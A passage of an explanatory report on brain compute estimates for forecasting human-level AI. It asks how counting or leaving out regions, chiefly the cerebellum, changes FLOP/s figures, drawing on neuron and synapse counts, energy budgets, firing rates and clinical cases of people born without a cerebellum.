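# Which Brain Regions Count Toward the Compute Needed for Human-Level AI

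## How brain compute estimates are made, and where the choice of regions enters

A brain compute estimate is an attempt to work out how fast a computer would have to run to do what a human brain does. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have relied on such estimates for decades, since the brain is the only working example of human-level ability and its size offers a clue to the hardware that this ability takes. The answers vary enormously. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page that collects published figures, gives a range from 1e12 to 1e28 arithmetic operations per second. (1e12 is shorthand for a 1 followed by twelve zeros.)

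Most debate over brain compute estimates is about how much detail a computer model of a brain cell needs, with less attention to which brain regions to count. The regions differ in structure and function, and people can lose some of them and still hold a conversation, so a machine that reasons and writes may not need a counterpart to every one.

### Neurons, synapses and FLOP/s

The brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that send and receive its signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A neuron receives signals mainly through branches called dendrites, and each signal raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse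 can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, and changing these weights is one of the main ways the brain learns.

Computer speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, can perform about 1e14 FLOP/s.

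An estimate in FLOP/s describes a computer that could replace the brain, since the brain itself does not do floating-point arithmetic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that converting between the two is awkward because neurons are noisy and their behaviour can depend on the exact timing of signals and on the surrounding chemistry. FLOP/s also leaves out memory and communication between chips, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies as the main hardware bottlenecks now for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain. The figure also covers only running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation.

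### The mechanistic formula

The fullest treatment of the subject is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and put the most weight on the "mechanistic method", which estimates compute by modelling the brain's neurons and synapses. The method relies on the idea that what happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends out, so a model that turns the right inputs into the right outputs can skip the rest of the cell's chemistry.

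In outline, the calculation is:

FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike) + (neurons × firing-decision cost) + learning

Carlsmith assumes the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second. At the low end, each of these requires one FLOP, to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. At the high end, each requires 100 FLOP, to account for how a synapse's effect rises and fades over time and for other complications. The resulting estimate for synaptic transmission is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

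Compute estimates depend heavily on the average firing rate, which comes largely from the cortex, the outer sheet of the brain. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy and the brain's supply is limited. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy available to the cortex allows an average of about 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. Carlsmith gives energy-based estimates like these the most weight, then applies the resulting rate to synapses throughout the brain. This would underestimate the compute of any region whose neurons fire much faster than those in the cortex.

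Firing-decision compute is the FLOP/s needed to work out when a neuron spikes. Carlsmith's lowest option is 100 FLOP/s per neuron, which assumes the very simple units of artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds. A compact spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich needs about 10,000. The highest option, a million, is for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. With 1e11 neurons, these come to 1e13, 1e15 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

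Firing decisions can take about as much compute as synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand or more to one. A synapse needs compute only when a spike reaches it, about once a second or less, while a model neuron may need an update every millisecond, so the difference in update rate roughly cancels the difference in number. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought a program could instead collect a neuron's inputs over a period and compute its spikes all at once, which would take less compute.

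Learning adds from under 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, depending on which learning rule the brain uses, which nobody knows. Carlsmith judges that other kinds of signalling, such as slow chemical broadcasts and the activity of non-neuronal cells, matter to brain function but would not add much to the total compute.

The overall range is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 1e15 is more likely than not enough to match what a human brain can do, if someone can create the software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He describes these numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they depend on a few contestable choices. For example, if a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, the starting point would rise to between 1e17 and 1e18.

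### The main parts of the brain

Neurons, synapses and spikes do not spread evenly over the brain. Its main parts are these:

| Part | Best-known roles |
|---|---|
| Neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the cerebrum | Perception, deliberate movement, language, planning and reasoning |
| Cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the back | Coordination and timing of movement, learning of physical skills; a debated part in thought |
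| Hippocampus | New memories of events; finding one's way |
| Amygdala | Emotional learning, above all about threats |
| Basal ganglia | Selecting actions, forming habits, learning from reward |
| Thalamus | Carrying sensory signals to the cortex, and signals between cortical areas |
| Hypothalamus | Hunger, thirst, body temperature, hormones |
| Brainstem | Breathing, heartbeat, wakefulness; the route to the spinal cord |

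The deep structures in this reference are the hippocampus and everything below it in the table. Many published counts are for the cerebral cortex, which is slightly larger than the neocortex because it includes older tissue such as the hippocampus.

The roles in the table are approximate, because the parts work in loops with one another and damage to one often disrupts what another does. Even within the cortex, neuroscientists seem to have moved away from the idea that each area is highly specialised for one task, as Carlsmith noted in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

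### A sum over regions

The mechanistic formula uses totals for the whole brain, but each total is a sum of regional ones. Written out, the calculation is:

FLOP/s = sum over regions of [(synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike) + (neurons × firing-decision cost) + learning]

Each region has its own values inside the brackets, and an estimator can keep or drop its term. Three ways of choosing are common enough to need names:

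- A whole-brain count totals every region.
- A cortex-only count totals the neocortex, with or without the deep structures that serve it.
- A task-specific count totals only the regions, or the share of activity, that a given task uses.

Carlsmith's estimate covers the whole brain because its target is every task that a human brain can perform. The report also assigns probabilities to ranges of FLOP/s for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse in the brain. The median, around 1e15 FLOP/s, therefore includes every region.

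How much leaving out a region lowers the estimate depends on which part of the formula dominates. Suppose an imaginary region has half the brain's neurons and a tenth of its synapses, and fires at the average rate. Ignoring learning, if synaptic transmission for the whole brain takes 1e15 FLOP/s and firing decisions take 1e13, leaving the region out lowers the total by about 10%. If synaptic transmission takes 1e14 and firing decisions take 1e15, leaving it out lowers the total by about 46%. The cerebellum has a similar imbalance, with about 80% of the brain's neurons and probably a much smaller share of its synapses.

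*Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* (Halilovic, 2026) reports a new study finding that a neuron can perform several computations at once using its hundreds of branches. Such results raise estimates of the firing-decision cost, which makes regions with many neurons appear to need more compute. But the cost may differ between types of cell. The highest firing-decision figures that Carlsmith discusses come partly from work by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of one neuron. Running the network takes about 1e7 FLOPs for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, which Carlsmith scales up to 1e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. The modelled neuron was a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, a large cell with extensive branches. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells, tiny cells in the cerebellum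 with few synapses each, and they probably need far less compute.

### What published estimates have totalled

Earlier authors chose their regions in different ways and rarely discussed the choice. Carlsmith quotes many of their calculations. In 1997 the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar multiplied about 2.4e14 (240 trillion) synapses in the cortex by a firing rate of 7.5 spikes per second to get 1.8e15 synaptic events per second for the cortex alone. In 2010 Sarpeshkar used the same number of synapses but described them as the connections among the brain's neurons. Either the 2010 description applied a cortical figure to the whole brain, or the 1997 label was wrong.

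The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 1998, and the physicist Max Tegmark, in 2017, both estimated the compute of the whole brain, starting from its roughly 1e11 neurons. Bostrom gave each neuron 5,000 synapses, with signals crossing them 100 times a second at 5 bits each, and arrived at 1e17 operations per second. Tegmark gave each neuron 10,000 connections and one firing per second, and arrived at 1e15 FLOP/s. The estimates differ mostly because of the firing rates they assume. A problem with both is that they apply one average synapse count to every neuron. Taken literally, this gives a granule cell in the cerebellum as many synapses as a cortical cell, and so puts about four fifths of the brain's synapses in the cerebellum.

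Other estimates follow the functional method, which takes the compute an artificial system needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up. The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the neural tissue at the back of the eye. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 1e9 calculations per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger by mass or volume, so the whole brain would need 1e14. This scaling counts every region in proportion to its size, whatever its function. Moravec preferred size to neuron count because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, objected that retinal and brain tissue are too different in structure to compare by volume, and favoured counting neurons. Using Carlsmith's figures, counting neurons would cut the multiplier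 to between 1,000 and 10,000, while counting synapses would raise it to between 1e5 and 1e6. The choice of measure therefore also affects how much each region contributes to the estimate.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based two estimates on different brain regions. In 2005, he used a simulation of 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, which required about 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron, and applied that rate to all 1e11 neurons in the brain, for a total of 1e15 calculations per second. In 2012, he built up an estimate from units of the neocortex and reached 1e14. Martins and colleagues made a more careful estimate in 2012. They estimated information-processing rates for different types of neurons in different regions and added them up, reaching about 5e16 bits per second for the whole brain. This figure does not convert directly into FLOP/s, but the calculation treats regions separately,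 which most others do not.

Newer work has not settled which regions to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (January 2026) uses Carlsmith's whole-brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s instead of making its own. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (May 2026) uses 1e16 FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten, as a rough unit for one brain. It bases its figure for the brain's storage capacity on 1e14 to 1e15 synapses in the human cortex, but Carlsmith gives the same range for the whole brain.

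*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) makes its own calculation, putting the human brain at between 86 petaFLOPS and 1.72 exaFLOPS (8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s). The lower figure works out at a million FLOP/s for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A separate calculation in the same paper, which assumes a storage capacity of 7.5 exabytes, gives 6.24 exaFLOPS. These figures all cover the whole brain and are at least 86 times Carlsmith's central judgement, a gap far larger than the choice of regions is likely to explain. Zanichelli and colleagues list among the field's unresolved questions whether an emulation could isolate the cortex or the cerebellum, and say that only modelling and experiment can determine what is essential.

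### Enough compute and the least compute

These figures can show that some amount of computation is enough without showing that less would fail. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge over a river when the builder knows of only one existing bridge there. If that bridge is brick, the builder can count its bricks. If it is steel, the builder can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either method might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but the minimum could be much lower, because the builder cannot learn the most economical design from one example. For the same reason, asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge, or how many FLOP/s are equivalent to a brain, makes little sense without saying more about the purpose of the comparison.

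Leaving a region out of a compute estimate differs from finding a better design because it requires no new theory of how to build the system. It does require evidence that the tasks in question can be done without that region, which can come from injured patients, other animals or measurements of the working brain. A cortex-only estimate of 5e14 FLOP/s, for example, is still a claim about how much compute is enough, but it rests on the extra premise that the missing regions aren't needed. A whole-brain estimate avoids that premise but gives a higher number.

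The gap between an amount of compute that is enough and the least amount needed may also vary with the task. Christiano expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with close to maximal efficiency while using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this idea. If Christiano is right, then for those tasks the two amounts are close, and an estimator could not leave out any large region.

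## The cerebellum's share of neurons, synapses, activity and energy

The cerebellum changes a compute estimate more than any other region does. It has about 80% of the brain's neurons, so it dominates any estimate that assigns the same amount of compute to each neuron. But it probably has only a few per cent of the synapses, and it uses roughly a tenth of the energy. The number of spikes passing through its synapses is uncertain, because nobody has a good measurement of how often its most common type of cell fires.

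### Counting the neurons

For decades textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons, usually without a reference. In an informal 2007 survey described in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009), most of the senior neuroscientists asked thought the number was already known, but none could name the original study. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009) reported the first direct count for the whole human brain. The average was 86.06 billion neurons, with 69.03 billion in the cerebellum, 16.34 billion in the cerebral cortex and 0.69 billion everywhere else.

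Azevedo and colleagues counted cells by turning brain tissue into a uniform liquid, because neuron density varies so much across the brain that counting in thin slices works poorly. They cut the brains of four men, aged 50 to 71 and dead of non-neurological causes, into three parts each. They ground up each part in a detergent that breaks open cells but leaves their nuclei intact, then shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread. After staining the DNA, they counted the nuclei in small samples and multiplied by the total volume. They used a second stain, which sticks to a protein found in most types of neuron and in no glial cells, to measure what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons. According to *All brains are made of this*, the method gives results similar to those of stereology, the standard way of estimating cell numbers from slices.

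In these counts, "cerebral cortex" includes the grey outer sheet (where the neurons are), the white matter underneath (mostly axons) and the hippocampus. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass with white matter, and the grey matter alone makes up 42%. The "rest of brain" consists of the basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus, midbrain and pons. Azevedo and colleagues left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because it had not been cut at the same level in every autopsy.

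The neuron stain also misses some neurons, including the cerebellum's Purkinje cells and some neurons in the brainstem. This makes little difference to the total. Even if every cell in the rest of the brain were a neuron the stain had missed, those cells would be only 5% of the brain's cells.

More seriously, the study used only four brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely calculated that such a small sample supports only a mean between 73 and 99 billion neurons. A later study of five women aged 71 to 84, using the same technique, gave an average of 67 billion, and Goriely found no satisfactory explanation for the gap. Roberto Lent, who co-authored the 2009 count and whose group carried out the later one, defended the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

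The cerebellum's share of the brain's neurons is much more certain than the total number. Older counts put 70 billion of about 85 billion neurons in the cerebellum, or 101 billion of a little over 120 billion, and both give a share slightly above 80%. Counts of the cortex alone vary more widely. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Combined with 69 billion cerebellar neurons, these would put the cerebellum's share between 76% and 86%.

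### From granule cells to Purkinje cells

The cerebellum fits so many neurons into 154 grams because most of them are tiny. Its outer layer, the cerebellar cortex, is a thin sheet that Neuroscience News' *‘Little Brain’ or Cerebellum Not So Little After All* compares to a crêpe crinkled into hundreds of folds. Signals enter the sheet along axons called mossy fibres, which end on granule cells. Each granule cell receives only about four of these inputs. Its own axon rises towards the surface, splits in two and runs along the fold for several millimetres as a "parallel fibre". This fibre passes through the broad, flat dendrites of many Purkinje cells and forms synapses with some of them. The Purkinje cells send out the result. Several kinds of smaller cell also connect to this route, most of them inhibitory, which means they make their targets less likely to fire.

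In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) estimated how much energy each type of cell uses in rats. They assumed that each Purkinje cell has about 26,000 active inputs and that learning has silenced 85% of the synapses from parallel fibres. If those 26,000 are the remaining 15%, a rat Purkinje cell has about 173,000 synapses in total.

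The human cerebellum has tens of millions of Purkinje cells, and 30 million is a generous round figure. If each has as many synapses as a rat Purkinje cell, together they have about 5.2e12. Inputs to the granule cells add only 2.8e11 (69 billion cells × 4 inputs each). Synapses on the inhibitory cells would raise the total somewhat, but it is probably around 5e12.

Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated in 2003 that the neocortex has about 1.5e14 synapses, which would put the cerebellum's share of the two regions' synapses at about 3%. Other figures for the cortex differ by a factor of a few. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives about 1e14 dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 6.6e8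 synapses per cubic millimetre, which implies about 4e14 synapses in the roughly 630 grams of cortical grey matter in the brains that Azevedo and colleagues studied. Across this range, the cerebellum's share is between 1% and 5%.

The weakest step is the use of rat figures for human Purkinje cells, which are larger and probably have more synapses each. If they had three times as many as in rats, the cerebellum's share would rise to about 9%. Scaling up from the rat by the number of granule cells gives a much higher share, but it is probably too high. Rats have about 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell, which works out at roughly 630 Purkinje synapses for each granule cell. Applied to 69 billion human granule cells, this gives 4.4e13 synapses, or 23% of the total for the two regions. But humans have over 2,000 granule cells for each Purkinje cell, so each Purkinje cell would need about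 1.5 million synapses. It seems more likely that a human granule cell contacts fewer Purkinje cells than a rat's does.

### The error of the average neuron

Like many others, Bostrom and Tegmark multiply all the brain's neurons by one typical number of synapses per neuron, but that number nearly always comes from the cortex. Dividing Pakkenberg's synapse total by 16.34 billion cortical neurons gives about 9,200 synapses each. Multiplying that by every neuron in the brain gives 7.9e14 synapses, about five times the 1.55e14 that the cortex and cerebellum probably have between them. Of the 7.9e14, 6.3e14 would be in the cerebellum, more than a hundred times the estimate above.

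The error is easy to make because the result looks reasonable. Aberlin, in *Special Delivery*, gives figures of 86 billion neurons and a quadrillion (1e15) synapses, which would be about 11,600 synapses per neuron, granule cells included. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, which estimates how much storage a map of every human synapse would take, multiplies the number of neurons by the average synapses per neuron and halves the result to avoid counting each synapse twice. This works only if the average includes granule cells as well as cortical neurons, and counts both the synapses a neuron receives and those it forms on other neurons. Many published averages count only the synapses received, in which case the halving is also wrong.

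The true average across the two regions is about 1,800 synapses per neuron, but almost no neuron has close to that number. Most have about four inputs, and most of the others have thousands.

This matters for estimates that start from the whole brain. The top of Carlsmith's range for synapses, 1e15, is more than twice what the highest cortical density above implies. His lower figure of 1e14 is close to the direct estimates. If a cortex-only count started from 1e15 synapses and removed the cerebellum's supposed four fifths, the subtraction would correct an error in the starting figure and save almost none of the compute that synapses need.

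### The share by each measure

The table gives the cerebellum's share by five measures. Its shares of mass, neurons and energy are fractions of the whole-brain total. Its shares of synapses and spikes are fractions of the total for the cerebellum and cortex only, because counts for the deep structures are poor.

| Measure | Cerebellum | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 154 g | 1,233 g, with white matter | 10% |
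| Neurons | 69.0 billion | 16.3 billion | 80% |
| Synapses | about 5e12 | about 1.5e14 | 3% |
| Energy (glucose per minute) | about 60 µmol | about 245 µmol | 13% |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 2.5e12 to 2.5e13 | 2.4e13 | 9% to 51% |

The last row assumes that granule cells fire 0.5 to 5 times a second and cortical neurons fire 0.16 times a second. Both assumptions are open to dispute.

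### Firing decisions

If every neuron needs the same number of FLOP/s, the cerebellum accounts for 80% of the compute for firing decisions. Leaving it out reduces the number of neurons counted from 86 billion to 17 billion. At the Izhikevich model's 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, for example, this lowers the compute for firing decisions from 8.6e14 FLOP/s to 1.7e14.

Assigning the same compute to every neuron is hard to defend, though, because a cortical pyramidal cell combines thousands of inputs along branching dendrites, while a granule cell combines about four. The energy a cell spends on processing its inputs is a rough guide to how much work it does. *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation* compares estimates of this energy for several cell types, and gives about 0.12 billion molecules of ATP (the cell's fuel) per second for a granule cell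 and 1.44 billion for a cortical pyramidal cell. If the compute needed for firing decisions followed the same 1 to 12 ratio, the cerebellum would account for about 26% of the two regions' total instead of 81%. Energy is an imperfect guide, since much of it goes to keeping the cell's voltage steady, but using it is probably more accurate than treating the two cells as equal.

The cerebellum's share of the compute also depends on how a program updates its neurons. Suppose, for illustration, that mossy fibres fire 10 times a second on average. A granule cell with four inputs would then receive about 40 signals a second, while a cortical neuron with 9,200 synapses and inputs firing at 0.16 spikes per second would receive about 1,500. A program that recalculated each cell only when a signal arrived would do far less work for the granule cell than for the cortical neuron, but one that updated every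 neuron each millisecond would update each 1,000 times a second.

### Energy

The cerebellum uses little energy for its number of neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) combined published rates of glucose use in awake mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and people with counts of their neurons. On average, a cortical neuron used about 1.5e-8 micromoles of glucose per minute and a cerebellar neuron about 0.87e-9, roughly 17 times less. Multiplying these averages by the human neuron counts gives about 60 micromoles per minute for the cerebellum, or 13% of the human brain's 468. The six species vary a good deal, and changing the cerebellar average by one standard deviation either way would put the share between 8% and 18%.

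Measurements per gram of tissue give a similar result. Howarth and colleagues cite measurements in conscious rats of 20.5 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute for the cerebellum and 33 to 50 for different areas of cortical grey matter. Multiplying these rates by the human masses gives the cerebellum 9% to 13% of the combined energy use of the cerebellum and cortical grey matter. Its share of the whole brain's energy use would be a little lower, because white matter and the deep structures also use energy.

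Even a tenth may overstate the cerebellum's share of signalling. Neurons spend energy pumping out charged atoms that leak in, even when the cells aren't firing, and granule cells have long axons with a lot of membrane to maintain. In Howarth and colleagues' model, keeping cells at their resting voltage takes 54% of signalling energy in the cerebellar cortex, compared with 20% in the cerebral cortex. If only the rest of the signalling energy counts, the cerebellum's share of the total for the two regions is about 8%, based on the model's rates per gram and the masses of the human regions.

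In the model, a Purkinje cell uses 62 times as much energy as a granule cell, but there are so many granule cells that they consume 67% of the cerebellum's signalling energy, compared with 15% for Purkinje cells. Most of the energy is used to receive and distribute incoming signals, and relatively little to produce the output. An estimate that counted only the Purkinje cells, which send out the result, would therefore leave out most of the cerebellum's activity.

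### How often the cells fire

The firing rates for the two regions come from very different evidence.

For the cortex, the main source is Lennie's energy-based limit of about 0.16 spikes per second. Lennie took the cortex's energy supply, subtracted the energy used for upkeep and for maintaining resting voltages, and divided the rest by the energy used by one spike and the synaptic signals it triggers.

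Lennie's figure may be somewhat low. Earlier energy budgets for the brain generally assumed, based on the squid giant axon, that a spike needs four times the theoretical minimum flow of sodium into the cell. Howarth and colleagues used newer measurements from mammals, which showed that cortical pyramidal cells need only 1.24 times the minimum. In their model, this reduces the energy used by everything connected with spiking by about 37%. If Lennie's calculation contains the same overestimate, the firing rate that the energy supply allows rises from 0.16 to about 0.26 spikes per second.

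A comparison with rats also suggests a higher firing rate in human cortex. Energy budgets for rat cortex assume about 4 spikes per second, 25 times Lennie's rate for humans, yet Herculano-Houzel found that energy use per neuron hardly differs between species. Each spike uses more energy in humans, whose cortical neurons have longer axons and more synapses, but it would have to use far more to explain a 25-fold gap. Lennie's upper figure of 0.94 spikes per second therefore deserves some weight, even though he reached it by understating the energy a spike uses.

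The same method does not work for granule cells, because spiking uses too little of their energy. In Howarth and colleagues' model, doubling the granule cells' rate from 3 to 6 spikes per second raises the cerebellar cortex's predicted signalling energy by only 17%, or about 2.2 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Measured energy use exceeds predicted signalling energy by 7.7 micromoles, which they attribute to cell upkeep. Rates well above 6 per second would still fit the measurements if upkeep used less than 7.7 micromoles. Their figure of 3 is an estimate, and they say there is "no good measurement" of the mean rate.

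Direct recordings give conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. In 2004 Paul Chadderton and colleagues recorded from individual granule cells in anaesthetised rats and found that the cells fired about once every two seconds without stimulation. Touching a rat's whiskers or face set off short bursts of spikes. This fits an older theory that only a small fraction of granule cells is active at once. But anaesthesia can reduce activity, and a rat lying still makes little use of its cerebellum.

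In 2017, Andrea Giovannucci and colleagues found much denser activity in awake mice. They used a microscope to track calcium, which enters neurons when they fire, in granule cells while the mice learned to close an eyelid before a puff of air. By the end of training, about two thirds of the cells responded around the time of the learned blink. The method shows which cells are active but does not reliably count spikes, and the recordings centred on the moments when the cerebellum was most involved. A cell that fires a burst at every blink could still average under one spike per second over a day.

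Together, the recordings are compatible with an average between about 0.5 and 5 spikes per second. The next table gives the cerebellum's share of the spikes passing through synapses in the two regions, assuming 5e12 synapses in the cerebellum and 1.5e14 in the cortex.

| Granule cells (spikes per second) | Cortex at 0.16 per second | Cortex at 0.94 per second | Cortex at 4 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
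| 0.1 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 51% | 15% | 4% |
| 10 | 68% | 26% | 8% |

The cerebellum's share is large only in the column with the lowest cortical rate. Those entries combine a human cortical rate, estimated from energy use, with granule cell rates that come from rodents or are guesses. The last column uses the rat budget's rate for cortical neurons, and the cerebellum's share there stays below 10% even if granule cells fire 10 times a second. Mixing species could be defensible, because granule cells may have changed less in size between rats and people than cortical cells, so their rate may have fallen less. As far as the published figures here show, no one has tested this in humans. A share between 3% and 20% seems the most reasonable working range, with 50% as an outer limit.

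Excluding silent synapses would lower the cerebellum's share. If 85% of the synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells do nothing when a spike arrives, a program could skip them, leaving about 7.8e11 active ones. With granule cells at 3 spikes per second and the cortex at 0.16, the share then falls from 38% to 9%. But the 85% figure comes from rat brain slices, and a system that keeps learning may need to track silent synapses in case they become active. Cortical synapses also often fail to release any transmitter when a spike arrives, so an estimator who applies this discount to the cerebellum should consider a smaller one for the cortex.

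Mossy fibres form only about 2.8e11 synapses on granule cells, but each may be very active. At the illustrative rate of 10 spikes per second, they would add 2.8e12 spikes through synapses per second to the cerebellum's total, slightly more than all the synapses on Purkinje cells carry when granule cells fire once every two seconds.

Martins and colleagues' 2012 estimate treated neuron types and brain regions separately, which avoided the error of assuming an average neuron, but its firing rates seem too high. They put the total at about 4.3e15 spikes through synapses per second. Spread over the 1.55e14 synapses of the cortex and cerebellum, that would be an average of nearly 30 spikes per second, over 100 times Lennie's figure. Their rates came from electrical recordings, which tend to pick up neurons that fire often and miss quiet ones. Separating the regions improves an estimate only if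 the rate for each region is reliable.

### What leaving out the cerebellum does to the total

The table below gives the final compute estimate with and without the cerebellum. The estimate uses values from Carlsmith's range for the compute per spike at a synapse and per firing decision, and firing rates of 0.16 spikes per second for cortical neurons and 1 for granule cells. It leaves out learning and the synapses of the deep structures.

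| FLOPs per spike through a synapse | FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | With the cerebellum | Without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.8e13 | 2.6e13 | 32% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.9e14 | 1.9e14 | 78% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.9e15 | 2.4e15 | 17% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.8e15 | 2.6e15 | 32% |

Only the second row shows a reduction of more than a third, and that result depends on counting as much compute for a granule cell as for a cortical neuron. If a granule cell's firing decisions take a twelfth as much compute, in line with the energy figures, the reduction in that row falls from 78% to 24%. Claiming a fivefold reduction from leaving out the cerebellum therefore requires assuming both that firing decisions dominate the brain's compute and that a cell with four inputs takes as much compute to model as one with thousands.

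## Thinking with a damaged or missing cerebellum

The case for leaving the cerebellum out of a compute estimate rests on the premise that a person can reason, talk and hold a job without one. Doctors have described a few people born with no cerebellum, and thousands who lost part of it later to a stroke, a tumour or a degenerative disease. Most of them can think and hold a conversation, but few of those who were thoroughly examined were unaffected.

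### People born without a cerebellum

In cerebellar agenesis, the cerebellum fails to develop. Most people with the diagnosis have a little cerebellar tissue, often part of the vermis, the strip that joins the two halves. Leck and Pickett (2021) reported two cases in *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* and could find fewer than 20 others in the literature, several of them infants.

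The best-known case is a 24-year-old Chinese woman whom Feng Yu and colleagues described in 2015. She went to hospital with dizziness and nausea, and scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. Her mother said she did not speak intelligibly until she was six or walk alone until she was seven. As an adult she was unsteady on her feet and slurred her words, but her movement problems were only mild to moderate, and she understood speech normally.

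Leck and Pickett's two patients also had no cerebellar tissue visible on MRI. One was a 55-year-old accountant who had been diagnosed with cerebral palsy at age two but had never had a brain scan before she came to them with back pain. She had poor balance all her life and had broken bones in falls. The other was a 70-year-old retired mechanic with severely slurred speech, whose mother took him out of school after grade 5. Leck and Pickett report no cognitive test scores for either patient, so the accountant's job is the main evidence of how well she could reason.

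Dagmar Timmann and colleagues carried out far more tests on a woman known as H.K., whose near-total agenesis was found at 59 by an MRI for sudden hearing loss. *Life without a cerebellum* (Lemon and Edgley, 2010) reports that she started speaking late, never learned to read or write, and handled objects clumsily. She also failed to learn a conditioned blink, a simple reflex that depends on the cerebellum in animals. She had mild to moderate deficits in IQ, planning, memory, spatial perception and attention. She worked in an electronics workshop.

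Some people with cerebellar agenesis fare much worse than others. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a 61-year-old man with severe cognitive impairment and a 26-year-old woman with mild impairment. Both had only a small piece of vermis, and the rest of each brain above the brainstem looked normal. The missing cerebellum alone can't explain the difference, which probably also depends on the cause of the agenesis and on damage elsewhere that a scan may miss.

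Some people with cerebellar damage also have obvious damage elsewhere in the brain. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) reports ten years of follow-up on a girl who lacked much of her cerebellum and also had a malformed cortex and seizures. She had a mild intellectual impairment at five, and her verbal memory had declined by 11. At 15 she cooperated too little to complete the full set of tests. The malformed cortex and seizures could also have contributed to these problems, so her case can't show how much came from the cerebellum.

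### The dispute over people with no symptoms

For decades, anatomy students at Cambridge learned from a preserved brain with almost no cerebellum. Staff believed that its owner, known as H.C., had moved normally, and in one version of the story he climbed roofs with loads of bricks. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein called this a myth, because he could find no evidence of how H.C. had moved, and every case of cerebellar agenesis with a full clinical description included clear movement problems.

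Richard Boyd, whose father first described H.C.'s brain in 1940, later found his father's file on the case. Boyd (2010) reports in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* that H.C. died in 1939 at the age of 76, and that his death certificate lists him as a manual labourer. A neurologist had found him "a simple man" with slow, slurred speech, a fair memory and limited general knowledge, who could get around without help. The clinical notes all date from his last nine years, after he had entered hospital with dementia, so they are little evidence of what he could do at 40.

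Lemon and Edgley thought H.C.'s file partly supported each side. H.C. had lived a long and useful life, but people who can get around without help may still be considerably disabled. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, call the idea of an unaffected person without a cerebellum a "neuromyth" and write that every well-studied case shows both movement and cognitive problems. Costanzo and colleagues, however, list reports of a six-year-old girl and a 58-year-old woman with no intellectual disability, and of a 22-year-old man whose only impairment was in movement. Reports of no symptoms sometimes reflect limited testing, but the 22-year-old's normal cognitive development is hard to reconcile with Fiez and Stoodley's claim unless his case doesn't count as well studied.

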